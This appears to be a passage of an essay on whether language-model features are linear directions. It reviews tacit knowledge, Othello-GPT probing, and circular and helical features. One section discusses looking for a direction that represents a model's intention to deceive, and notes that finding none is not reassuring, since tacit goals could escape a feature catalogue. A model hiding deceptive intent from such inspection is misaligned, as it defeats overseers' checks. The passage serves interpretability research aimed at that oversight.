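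The knight heads look like tacit knowledge, because the rule appears in how they route information between squares, but they don't prove that the network lacks a stored version as well. The input also helps the network by marking which squares some piece or other could reach from each square in one move.

The neuron that picks out "queen" in the worked example is a much smaller case of tacit knowledge. It applies the rule "royal and female", which no activation contains, but royalty and femaleness are both directions. A model can therefore follow tacit rules while storing all its variables linearly. Tacit knowledge refutes the strong claim only if the tacit rules themselves count as something the model represents.

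Philosophers disagree about whether a system represents the rules it executes. Spitzer argues that anything that carries information, and has the function of doing so, is a representation, and that a calculator's circuitry meets both conditions. If so, the strong claim is false of almost any useful network, because the weights represent rules that no direction stands for. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) reports Ramsey's opposing view that tacit representations aren't really representations. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) takes a middle position. A system that merely executes a rule has some information because it does so, but it doesn't know or believe the rule, because it can't use the rule in reasoning.

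The strong claim is about variables in activations, so it seems unfair to count rules in the weights against it. But the claim then covers less than it seemed to, because every feature could be a direction even if much of what the model knows is not a feature. For example, a fact about a coffee shop might stay in the weights until a prompt calls for it. The activations might then represent the shop as a combination of more general features, in which case the shop would not need a direction of its own.

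A claim that a language model tacitly knows something can be as testable as a claim about a direction. "Tacit" would mean little if it applied to any system that behaved as though it followed a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses a stricter notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. An image classifier's behaviour might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", but the classifier tacitly knows one of these rules only if the rule describes a structure inside it that causes the behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the structure. Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited the part of a language model that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris so that it linked the tower to Berlin. The model then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

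### Tree search and its interim results

Smith gives a starker example in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. Suppose AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because, after a search 200 moves deep, the positions that follow A look better on average. This preference is tacit, and the reasons for it may be represented only in the system as a whole.

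The example has two weaknesses as evidence about language models. First, AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, so the example doesn't show a network's activations lacking a feature. Smith would be "fairly surprised" to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and offered the case only as a clear proof that tacit computation is possible. Second, the search keeps a good deal of explicit information, even though nobody could find the reason for choosing A in any single record. In engines of this type, the network predicts the outcome of each position the search reaches, promising moves get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited move.

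Dennett had allowed for this in the case of the calculator, which, in the passage Spitzer quotes, has explicit representations of the question, the answer and "a variety of interim results". Smith likewise accepted that tacit computation might often produce explicit representations, and that a model presumably has some variable for the move it has chosen. But he argued that this variable records the decision, not the reasons for it.

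Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents more than the move it chooses. They ran it without the external search on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers replaced the activation at one square with the activation from a slightly altered position, and measured how much the log-odds of the right first move fell. At layer 10, replacing the activation at the square where White's second move would land reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most important other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the two positions, the average reduction was 0.55.

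A probe could read where the next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. So a network that does something like looking ahead may produce intermediate results that researchers can find. This weakens the tacit argument as a reason for pessimism about interpretability.

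It gives less help to the strong claim, because the probe was not linear. Jenner and colleagues copied its form from an attention head that seemed to carry information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. To score a candidate square y, it combines the activation there, h(y), with the activation h(t) at the square where the first move lands:

score(y) = h(y) · M h(t) + constant

Here M is a matrix that the probe learns. For any one position, M h(t) is a direction, but it changes between positions, and the linear hypothesis requires a fixed one. A linear probe might also have worked. The experiment shows that the network represents its next move explicitly, but not that it does so with a direction.

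### The regress

Smith also argued that explaining everything by features leads to a regress. A player might choose a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board, but then something has to choose a legal move on the mental board, which is almost the same problem. Adding another picture would only repeat the problem, so at some point a mechanism must do the job without consulting a representation of how to do it.

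Similarly, saying that a model has an Arabic feature only begins to explain how it recognizes Arabic. Smith points out that a feature that merely detects the Arabic alphabet would be quite different from one that is also sensitive to grammar. Both might be directions, and both might be active on the same passages, so a researcher would have to trace how the model computes them to tell them apart. Smith suggests that interpretability researchers may be wrong to treat features as basic and circuits as connections between them, because circuits may be more basic and features may sometimes be their by-products.

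The regress is a good argument against the idea that a list of features could by itself explain how a model understands anything, but it doesn't show that any feature is nonlinear. The "royal and female" neuron stops the regress after one step, since it computes its result from two directions without representing the rule. A residue of earlier computation can also still affect what a model does. Leela's information about its next move is such a residue, and changing it alters the move the network chooses now.

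### Variables with no meaning outside the program

Smith's loop counter could be represented linearly without corresponding to anything in the text. Smith considered a possible exception, a feature for "the nth item in a list", which researchers may already have observed. But a model writes a list over many runs of the network, one for each token, so the item's number is a property of the text the model is processing. A true loop counter would exist within a single run. Smith saw no reason why the residual stream shouldn't contain such variables, unless transformers can do only shallow computations in one run.

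The passages that most activate an SAE entry can mislead readers about its meaning, even when it does have a meaning in the text. In small models, Smith found entries that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Across a whole dataset, many of them seemed to stand for something more specific. Smith concluded, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. These objections apply to monosemanticity rather than to the strong claim.

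### Examples and guarantees

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether researchers want examples or guarantees. Researchers who suspect that a model represents an intention to deceive can look for a direction that corresponds to it. If they find one and show that it affects the model's behaviour, they have learned something important. The weak claim is enough to make this search worthwhile. But finding nothing would be reassuring only if the model could not represent the intention in another form. "Enumerative safety", the plan to check a complete catalogue of a model's features, therefore needs both the strong claim and monosemanticity.

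Tacit goals would be a further problem for the plan. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their reproductive fitness, through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere. Dennett gives a smaller example, in which a programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit goal of getting it out early.

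Cummins worked out how this could happen. Suppose the program checks its least valuable pieces first, moves on to a more valuable piece only if it finds no good move, and scores moves partly by how aggressive they are. Aggressive moves are rare early in the game, so the program soon rejects the other pieces' moves and gets to the queen. The piece values and the scores are explicit, and each looks harmless. An inspector could list them all and miss the fault, which comes from the order in which the program uses them.

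A complete list would also leave open which entries determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solved at an intermediate layer before choosing a different move at the end. Predicting the network's move from the intermediate solution would have failed on all of them. The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead tests and found that the right future moves were still represented and still affected the output. In 63.4% of cases the right move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final MLP overturned it. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and when the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

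### Replies and Smith's later review

One commenter under the essay doubted that existing techniques could show whether the strong claim was false or was true but involved features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure could count against the claim if it clearly served a purpose in the model's computation but didn't fit the description in terms of directions. Smith cited circular features as evidence against the version with one direction per feature, but acknowledged that a defender could always adopt a vaguer definition of "feature", which would make the claim harder to disprove. Olah had already moved to a broader definition, and Smith thought that most of the essay's arguments still applied to it. They do, because the points about tacit rules, the regress and loop counters don't depend on how many dimensions a feature has.

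Another commenter gave a reason to expect directions in at least some places. If a layer must make a yes-or-no decision using a feature, a boundary separates the two answers, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary can represent the feature. Smith replied that such arguments were somewhat convincing but that the question was ultimately empirical. For Smith, the best reason to believe in linear representations was that people kept finding robust ones.

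Smith later reviewed the essay and said it had been too cautious. Smith wrote that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. In another comment, Smith admitted hedging to avoid writing a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed". By the time of the review, Smith thought that the field had largely given up the view the essay criticized, and that SAEs were still useful for exploring a model but not for finding its true variables.

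Smith reached the firmer verdict mainly because of the regress, which Smith had come to think probably refutes any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. Smith also regretted not separating out a more modest version, in which directions are the model's main internal format but need not mean anything to a person. Smith called this version "more defensible" but remained sceptical of it. It is close to the strong claim as defined here, and the regress doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require a feature that a model demonstrably uses but does not store as a direction.

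## The case for assuming linearity and testing it

Researchers have to choose their methods before anyone knows whether the strong claim is true. Some respond to doubts about it by arguing that a hypothesis can be worth assuming for what people discover by working with it, even if it later turns out to be false. They treat linearity as a working prior, an assumption that guides research until tests go against it.

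### Caloric and the combustion engine

Olah made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. He also raised the objection that it might be dangerous to study networks as though their representations were linear when nobody knows for sure that they are. He answered that there is "a virtue in taking hypotheses seriously" and pushing them as far as they will go. Many scientific theories were wrong, but people still learned a lot by working under them.

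He called this the heart of what Thomas Kuhn meant by "normal science". Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, used the term for the everyday work of scientists who share a framework and solve the problems it raises without questioning its foundations. In Kuhn's view, a detailed framework gives scientists precise expectations, so they notice when a result doesn't fit, and enough such results can eventually lead them to abandon the framework.

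Olah got his example from Tom Henighan, a colleague and former physicist. Physicists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot objects into cool ones. The theory seems silly now, but Olah pointed out that it is hard to design an experiment that disproves it. He added that the people who developed the first combustion engines believed in it.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to analyze steam engines in 1824. He pictured caloric falling from an engine's hot boiler to its cold condenser and doing work on the way, as falling water turns a mill. He concluded that the greatest possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, which is still standard physics. But he also wrongly assumed that all the caloric reached the condenser. An engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat and does 100 joules of work releases only 900 joules of heat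 to the condenser.

Caloric also shows that people can keep a productive assumption long after evidence against it appears. In 1798, Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the boring went on, although the theory implied that the metal would eventually run out of caloric. Many physicists kept the theory for another half-century.

Engine builders could check their work without relying on caloric theory, because they could see whether the engine ran. Researchers who steer a language model can similarly check their work by reading the text it produces. But they have no such check when they look for a direction that represents deception and find none. The caloric argument is therefore a better reason to look for concepts with linear methods than to rule concepts out with them.

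Olah gave another reason, to do with morale. Most scientific hypotheses turn out to be wrong, so it is hard to keep working on one. He thought society benefits from people who are "almost irrationally dedicated" to particular hypotheses. Even if they fail, everyone else learns that the idea failed after a serious attempt. He also thought that such people should be able to step back and recognise how confident they ought to be.

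### Practical reasons to start with linear methods

Linear methods have advantages even if the strong hypothesis is false. A linear probe is a small regression that standard software fits quickly, and steering takes a single vector addition. Linear methods also make it easier to trace where a feature came from. Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's output is the sum of contributions from each component that wrote to the stream. If the output is 2.0, a researcher can find, for example, that one attention head added 2.5 and an MLP subtracted 0.5. A nonlinear probe's output generally can't be split up this way.

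Another advantage is that a linear probe can't do much computation of its own. Suppose a model's activations contained only a list of the moves in a chess game. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules, replay the moves and report the correct position, even if the model had never computed it. In an early study mentioned by Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover distances in the grammatical trees of sentences. They made the probe linear so that it couldn't learn to parse the sentences itself, not to support a hypothesis about linearity.

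Even a linear probe can score well merely because much of the answer is easy to predict from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor, the best score obtainable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the whole input. A probe is informative only to the extent that its score exceeds the floor.

Experiments can also show that a linear claim is false. If a model stores and uses a feature as a direction, a linear probe should detect the feature in new examples, and moving the activation along that direction should change the output as if the feature had changed. The claim that an activation contains a feature "in some form" predicts much less, because it is true of any activation from which one could reconstruct the input.

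### A network trained on Othello moves

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah named "the Li-Nanda exchange" as an example of the evidence for linear representations. The exchange concerned a network trained on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

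Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers (Lee and colleagues' survey lists seven), and its activations have 512 entries. Its only input was the list of squares where players had placed discs, with no rules and no description of the board or the discs' two colours.

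After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games couldn't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another version without the games that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the trained network but 25.4% in the random one. The nonlinear probe therefore couldn't have computed the board itself from the traces of the moves that any network would preserve.

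Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used the information. They adjusted its activations, from a middle layer onwards, until the nonlinear probe decoded a board on which one disc had changed colour. They then counted the network's errors, which were the moves it predicted that were illegal on the altered board and the legal moves it missed. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

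Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This looked like a counterexample to the strong claim, because the network clearly used the state of the board but linear probes couldn't recover it.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, then working independently, described a disagreement about the result in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. According to Nanda, who heard about it later and second-hand, Olah had discussed the result with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

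Nanda also leaned towards a linear representation, although he considered the successful edits moderate evidence against one. If he was right, Li and colleagues had probed for the wrong feature, and their nonlinear probe had computed the colours from simpler features that the network stored as directions. He looked for those features by examining the network's components.

He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

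This suggested that the network tracked whose disc was on a square rather than the disc's colour. Nanda called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These labels suit the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides. If every disc on a board changed colour, White's legal moves would be the ones Black had before, so a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can use the same computation for both players.

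The table shows the four possible cases for an occupied square. The turn t is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The owner m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Player to move | Disc | Whose disc | Turn, t | Owner, m |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | −1 | +1 |

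The disc is black when t and m are equal and white when they differ. A rule that depends on whether two yes-or-no values differ is called an exclusive or, or XOR. If the network stores t and m as directions, a linear probe for black can only compute a score of the form

w₁t + w₂m + c

The scores for the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white ones. So no choice of weights can make both black cases score higher than both white ones, just as with "royal or female, but not both".

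A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons to solve the problem:

ReLU(t + m) + ReLU(−t − m)

This equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something similar. If so, the probe would have identified the colours correctly even though the network stored only whose turn it was and whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

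This also explains the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white. After n moves there are n + 4 discs on the board, so over 59 moves an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colours by tossing a coin would be right on an average of 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares, or 73.4%. The linear probes on Li and colleagues' random network were right on 73.3%. On the trained network they were right on 79.6%, which would mean getting about 62% of the colours right if they made no mistakes on empty squares.

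### The linear board

Wattenberg had expected a nonlinear representation but joined Nanda in writing up the linear one. In Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99% accuracy in the middle of the network and peaked at 99.6%. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer, with the original study's error rates converted to accuracies.

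| Probe | Labels | Original study, 2022 | Follow-up, 2023 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6% |

Both studies used the same trained network but fitted and tested their probes on different samples of games, which may be why the figures for black and white differ slightly. Their results for random networks are harder to reconcile. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of 34% to 37%, below the roughly 47% a probe would get by always predicting "empty". Li and colleagues' baseline of about 73% is more plausible, since it matches the count of occupied squares.

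Editing the board also became simpler. Li and colleagues had needed repeated steps of gradient descent to change an activation x. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction v for the new state of a square at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

When they changed a disc's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 they recorded for the nonlinear method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

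Nanda and colleagues then used the directions to investigate how the network computes the state of the board. A square is empty if no move has been played there, so the network can identify empty squares from the list of moves. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each move to later positions. The vectors they write point roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, with an average cosine of −0.86. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% immediately after them. Some heads attended only to the moves of the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network represents whose piece is on a square rather than the piece's colour.

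The linear board representation didn't explain everything the network did. Late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that it had simpler ways to find legal moves when few empty squares were left. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions at this stage, so it seems to have used more than one method.

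In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a separate team of Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu trained their own Othello networks and also found a linear representation of opposing pieces that affected the choice of moves. Hazineh and Zhang's poster on the work adds that even a network with one layer and one attention head held linear information about the board.

### What would have counted against linearity

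A sceptic could instead say that linear probes failed and a believer in linearity changed the feature until the probes worked. Lee and colleagues object to this kind of change, which can protect a claim of linearity from any counterexample.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of feature can be a matter of perspective. In an example Wattenberg contributed, a model calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural, since Newton's law uses the square, but both fit the neuron's values.

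The evidence for changing the labels from colour to ownership goes beyond a good probe score. Nanda got the idea from a neuron, not by trying out definitions until a linear probe succeeded. The same two labels then worked for all 64 squares, and they led to new predictions about what would happen if someone edited the activations. Olah has recommended the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how definitions can usefully change during research. Lakatos judged such changes by whether the revised theory predicts anything new that turns out to be true, and the change to ownership meets that standard.

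One of Nanda's tests could have counted against the linear hypothesis whether he used colour or ownership as labels. He trained linear probes only on Black's turns, when "black" and "mine" mean the same thing. If these probes had failed too, the alternation of turns couldn't have been the reason, and switching from colour to ownership wouldn't have helped. But they were almost perfect. They also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped black and white in their answers, as they should if the network stores ownership.

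The edits could also have failed. Suppose adding the "mine" direction had changed the probe's output but not the moves the network predicted, while the nonlinear edits still worked. Then the linear probe would probably have found a by-product of the representation that the network used. After either failure, a defender of linearity could still have proposed some other linear feature, but doing so without evidence would have been the kind of rescue Lee and colleagues object to.

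Nanda considered the Othello result only moderate evidence that models in general learn linear representations. Othello is much simpler than language, and the network probably had more capacity than it needed. Two directions per square take up 128 of its 512 dimensions, which leaves enough room for a network that only has to predict legal moves. A language model has to represent far more features and may be more likely to learn a compact nonlinear code.

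Olah's successful prediction deserves only modest credit, because he and Wattenberg disagreed about a question with two main answers, and one of them was likely to be right. A long record of such predictions, including the failures, would be better evidence of how reliable the linearity assumption is.

### Nonlinear until shown otherwise

One could instead assume that a representation is nonlinear until experiments show that it is linear. Linear functions are a small subset of all functions, and a model built from nonlinear layers isn't restricted to them. Given enough data, a flexible probe can also find anything a linear probe can, so starting with a flexible probe seems less likely to miss a feature. On this view, researchers who claim that a feature is a direction should have to show that nothing more complicated fits better.

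A nonlinear representation, meaning one that no single direction captures, could be a circle, an XOR of two directions, or a code in which different sizes of the same vector have unrelated meanings. These possibilities lead to different experiments, so someone who assumes only that the representation is nonlinear has no particular edit to try and no clear result that would prove the assumption wrong.

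A flexible probe is also poor evidence of which features a model stores. In the Othello case, anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, or its owner from its colour. A nonlinear probe can do either calculation, so it should succeed for both sets of labels whichever one the network stores. Linear probes were 75.0% accurate for colour and 99.6% accurate for owner, and from that difference Nanda and colleagues could tell which variables were easy to read from the network.

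But if Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they would have found an error rate close to a random network's, and they might reasonably have concluded that Othello-GPT didn't represent the colours of the discs. The nonlinear probe showed that it did, and the nonlinear edits showed that this information affected its predictions. Without the gap between the two kinds of probe, Nanda would have had no puzzle to solve. The episode therefore supports assuming that a linear explanation exists, while using nonlinear methods to find out when we have missed it.

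The convenience of linear representations can tempt researchers to skip testing for nonlinear ones. Nanda wrote that linear representations are "just really convenient to reverse-engineer", and that a nonlinear representation of the board in Othello-GPT would have made him notably more pessimistic about interpretability. Convenience is a good reason to hope for linearity and to check for it early, but it isn't evidence that models are linear. People who have built their methods on the assumption also have an incentive to explain away results that count against it.

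Assuming linearity is riskier when a whole field does it. Lee and colleagues argue that papers citing one another's linear results can create an illusion of theoretical support, even when the results come from different features and layers. If linearity fails in a particular case, the researchers' observations still hold, but their reason for choosing a linear method is weaker. We also can't tell whether a nonlinear method would have worked better if nobody has tried one.

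Success can also end an investigation too early. The linear probes for the Othello board were already 99% accurate in 2023, but they treated the board as 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, went back to the same network and looked for a pattern among the directions. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It also computes a matrix B from the activation, and it scores a square and label as

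score = r · Bf

This probe was also 99% accurate, although it had only 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it.

This result is consistent with linearity because the matrix B depends linearly on the activation. For any given square and label, the score is still a dot product between the activation and a fixed direction. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure, but they don't claim that the network uses separate vectors for squares and labels. Their probe also requires the researcher to know in advance what kind of structure to look for. Still, they found an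 organisation that a list of separate directions doesn't show, in a network that many people had already studied.

Olah thought it useful for society to have lots of people dedicated to a hypothesis, provided they did this "for different things". If almost everyone works on linear representations, the field may learn how far that assumption holds, but it won't learn much about the alternatives. A failure to find nonlinear features is stronger evidence against them if people have searched for them as persistently as for linear ones.

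## Do circular and curved features refute the strong claim?

Several language models store weekdays, months and numbers on circles or other curves, which is the best-known evidence against the strong claim. Smith cited these curves against the idea that every feature has its own direction, while Olah widened his definition of linearity to include them.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is then about 51 degrees past the previous one. The last column of the table gives each day's dot product with the direction for Tuesday.

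| Day | Position | Dot product with Tuesday |
|---|---|---:|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.62 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.22 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.22 |

A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Tuesday and no other day, and the same method works for the other six. A researcher who trained these seven probes would find that they all work and have no reason to suspect that the days are arranged in a circle.

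No single coordinate gives the day. The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. A tilted direction can give all seven days different values, but those values can't follow the order of the week, because a value that rises along part of the circle must fall again on the way back to its start. Even along the direction that best separates the days, some are only 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart.

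Word arithmetic fails as well. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which points between Wednesday and Thursday. To move every day forward by one, a model has to rotate the circle, which it can't do by adding a fixed vector.

A straight path between two points on the circle also leaves the circle. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which lies in the correct direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. On a circle of twelve months, the point halfway between January and July is the centre, which doesn't represent any month.

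### When two dimensions make one feature

Two coordinates describe any point in a plane, so a defender of one-dimensional linearity could say that the model simply has two features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) proposes a test for when this is legitimate. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent (the paper's example is latitude and longitude) or never active together (breeds of dog). Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

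A circle is irreducible under this definition. Its coordinates depend on each other, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and both are nonzero for most points on the circle. Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. One is the minimum information the two coordinates share across all rotations, and the other is the largest fraction of points within a narrow band. The scores measure how reducible a feature is, and Engels and colleagues concede that judging whether a feature is reducible from these scores may be subjective.

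Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features. An SAE could cover a circle with two dictionary entries, but it would be penalised for using both at almost every point. It should instead learn many entries that point to different places around the circle. Neighbouring entries will have similar directions, so they grouped the entries by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes these formed.

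In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the researchers found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They found similar circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, but the three groups also scored highly, ranking 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions along which the points varied second and third most. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present and set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

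### Changing the day

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues tested several models on 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

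For Mistral and Llama, the researchers took the activation at the word for the day and fitted a linear map from its five main components to a circle. They then replaced the day's position with the ideal point on the circle for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model used the circle, moving the point from Monday to Thursday while leaving the prompt "Two days from Monday is" unchanged should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

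In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer was ahead of the old one by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, or about 13 to 1. Using the plane the SAE had found, instead of fitting a new one, gave 2.01, or about 7 to 1.

They also set activations to points inside and outside the circle, with radii from 0 to 2, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. This supports Olah's scaling condition. Times between two days also fell on the circle. For example, in a late layer, "very late on Monday" was between Monday and Tuesday.

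These experiments are strong evidence that the models use the information on the circle, but weaker evidence that they represent the day of the week as a single two-dimensional feature, because inserting Thursday's point on the circle is the same as inserting Thursday's direction. We also don't know how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few, and couldn't tell whether that was because few exist or because their method missed the rest.

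### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C applied to a short list of quantities:

activation(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry places the numbers along a line and the others place them around circles, so the result is a helix in up to nine dimensions. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with T = 2 encodes whether the number is even.

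To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, one of the three models, on a sum with the wrong first number. They inserted the activation that the helix predicted for the right number and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. At the best layer, the increase was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A fit with the same number of principal components gave 6.13, and one with powers of *a* instead of sines and cosines gave 3.09. The helix also did better than the principal components on subtraction, but worse on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the representations of numbers may have structure that a helix doesn't describe.

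They call the method of addition the "Clock" algorithm. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b, and later layers turn this into an answer. Rotating one number's circles by the angles of the other would require products such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The researchers suspect that the models use identities like this one, but could not isolate the step in which they do.

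The models could instead have added the two positions along the line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark think this would be less accurate because the positions are noisy. Neighbours on a line of 100 numbers are 1% of the range apart, so a small error changes the answer, while neighbours on the circle for the last digit are 36 degrees apart.

### Counting characters

Another curve helps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predict where a line of text should end. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although its input is only tokens, not an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, including Olah, studied how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026).

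After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A researcher who had only run the probe might reasonably have reported a direction for line length. The team's sparse dictionary had ten features for the character count, each covering a range of counts. In one prompt, for example, one feature was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

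To change the count, they subtracted the average activation for the real number of characters and added the average for another number. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Erasing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

The model also uses the curve to compare the character count so far with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so the dot product is large when a specific number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The computation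 therefore starts with curves and ends with a result that can be read along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues say that one can describe the count either as ten features or as one curve. The list of features is easier to find automatically, but it breaks a simple operation into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax".

### Why a curve can be easier to read

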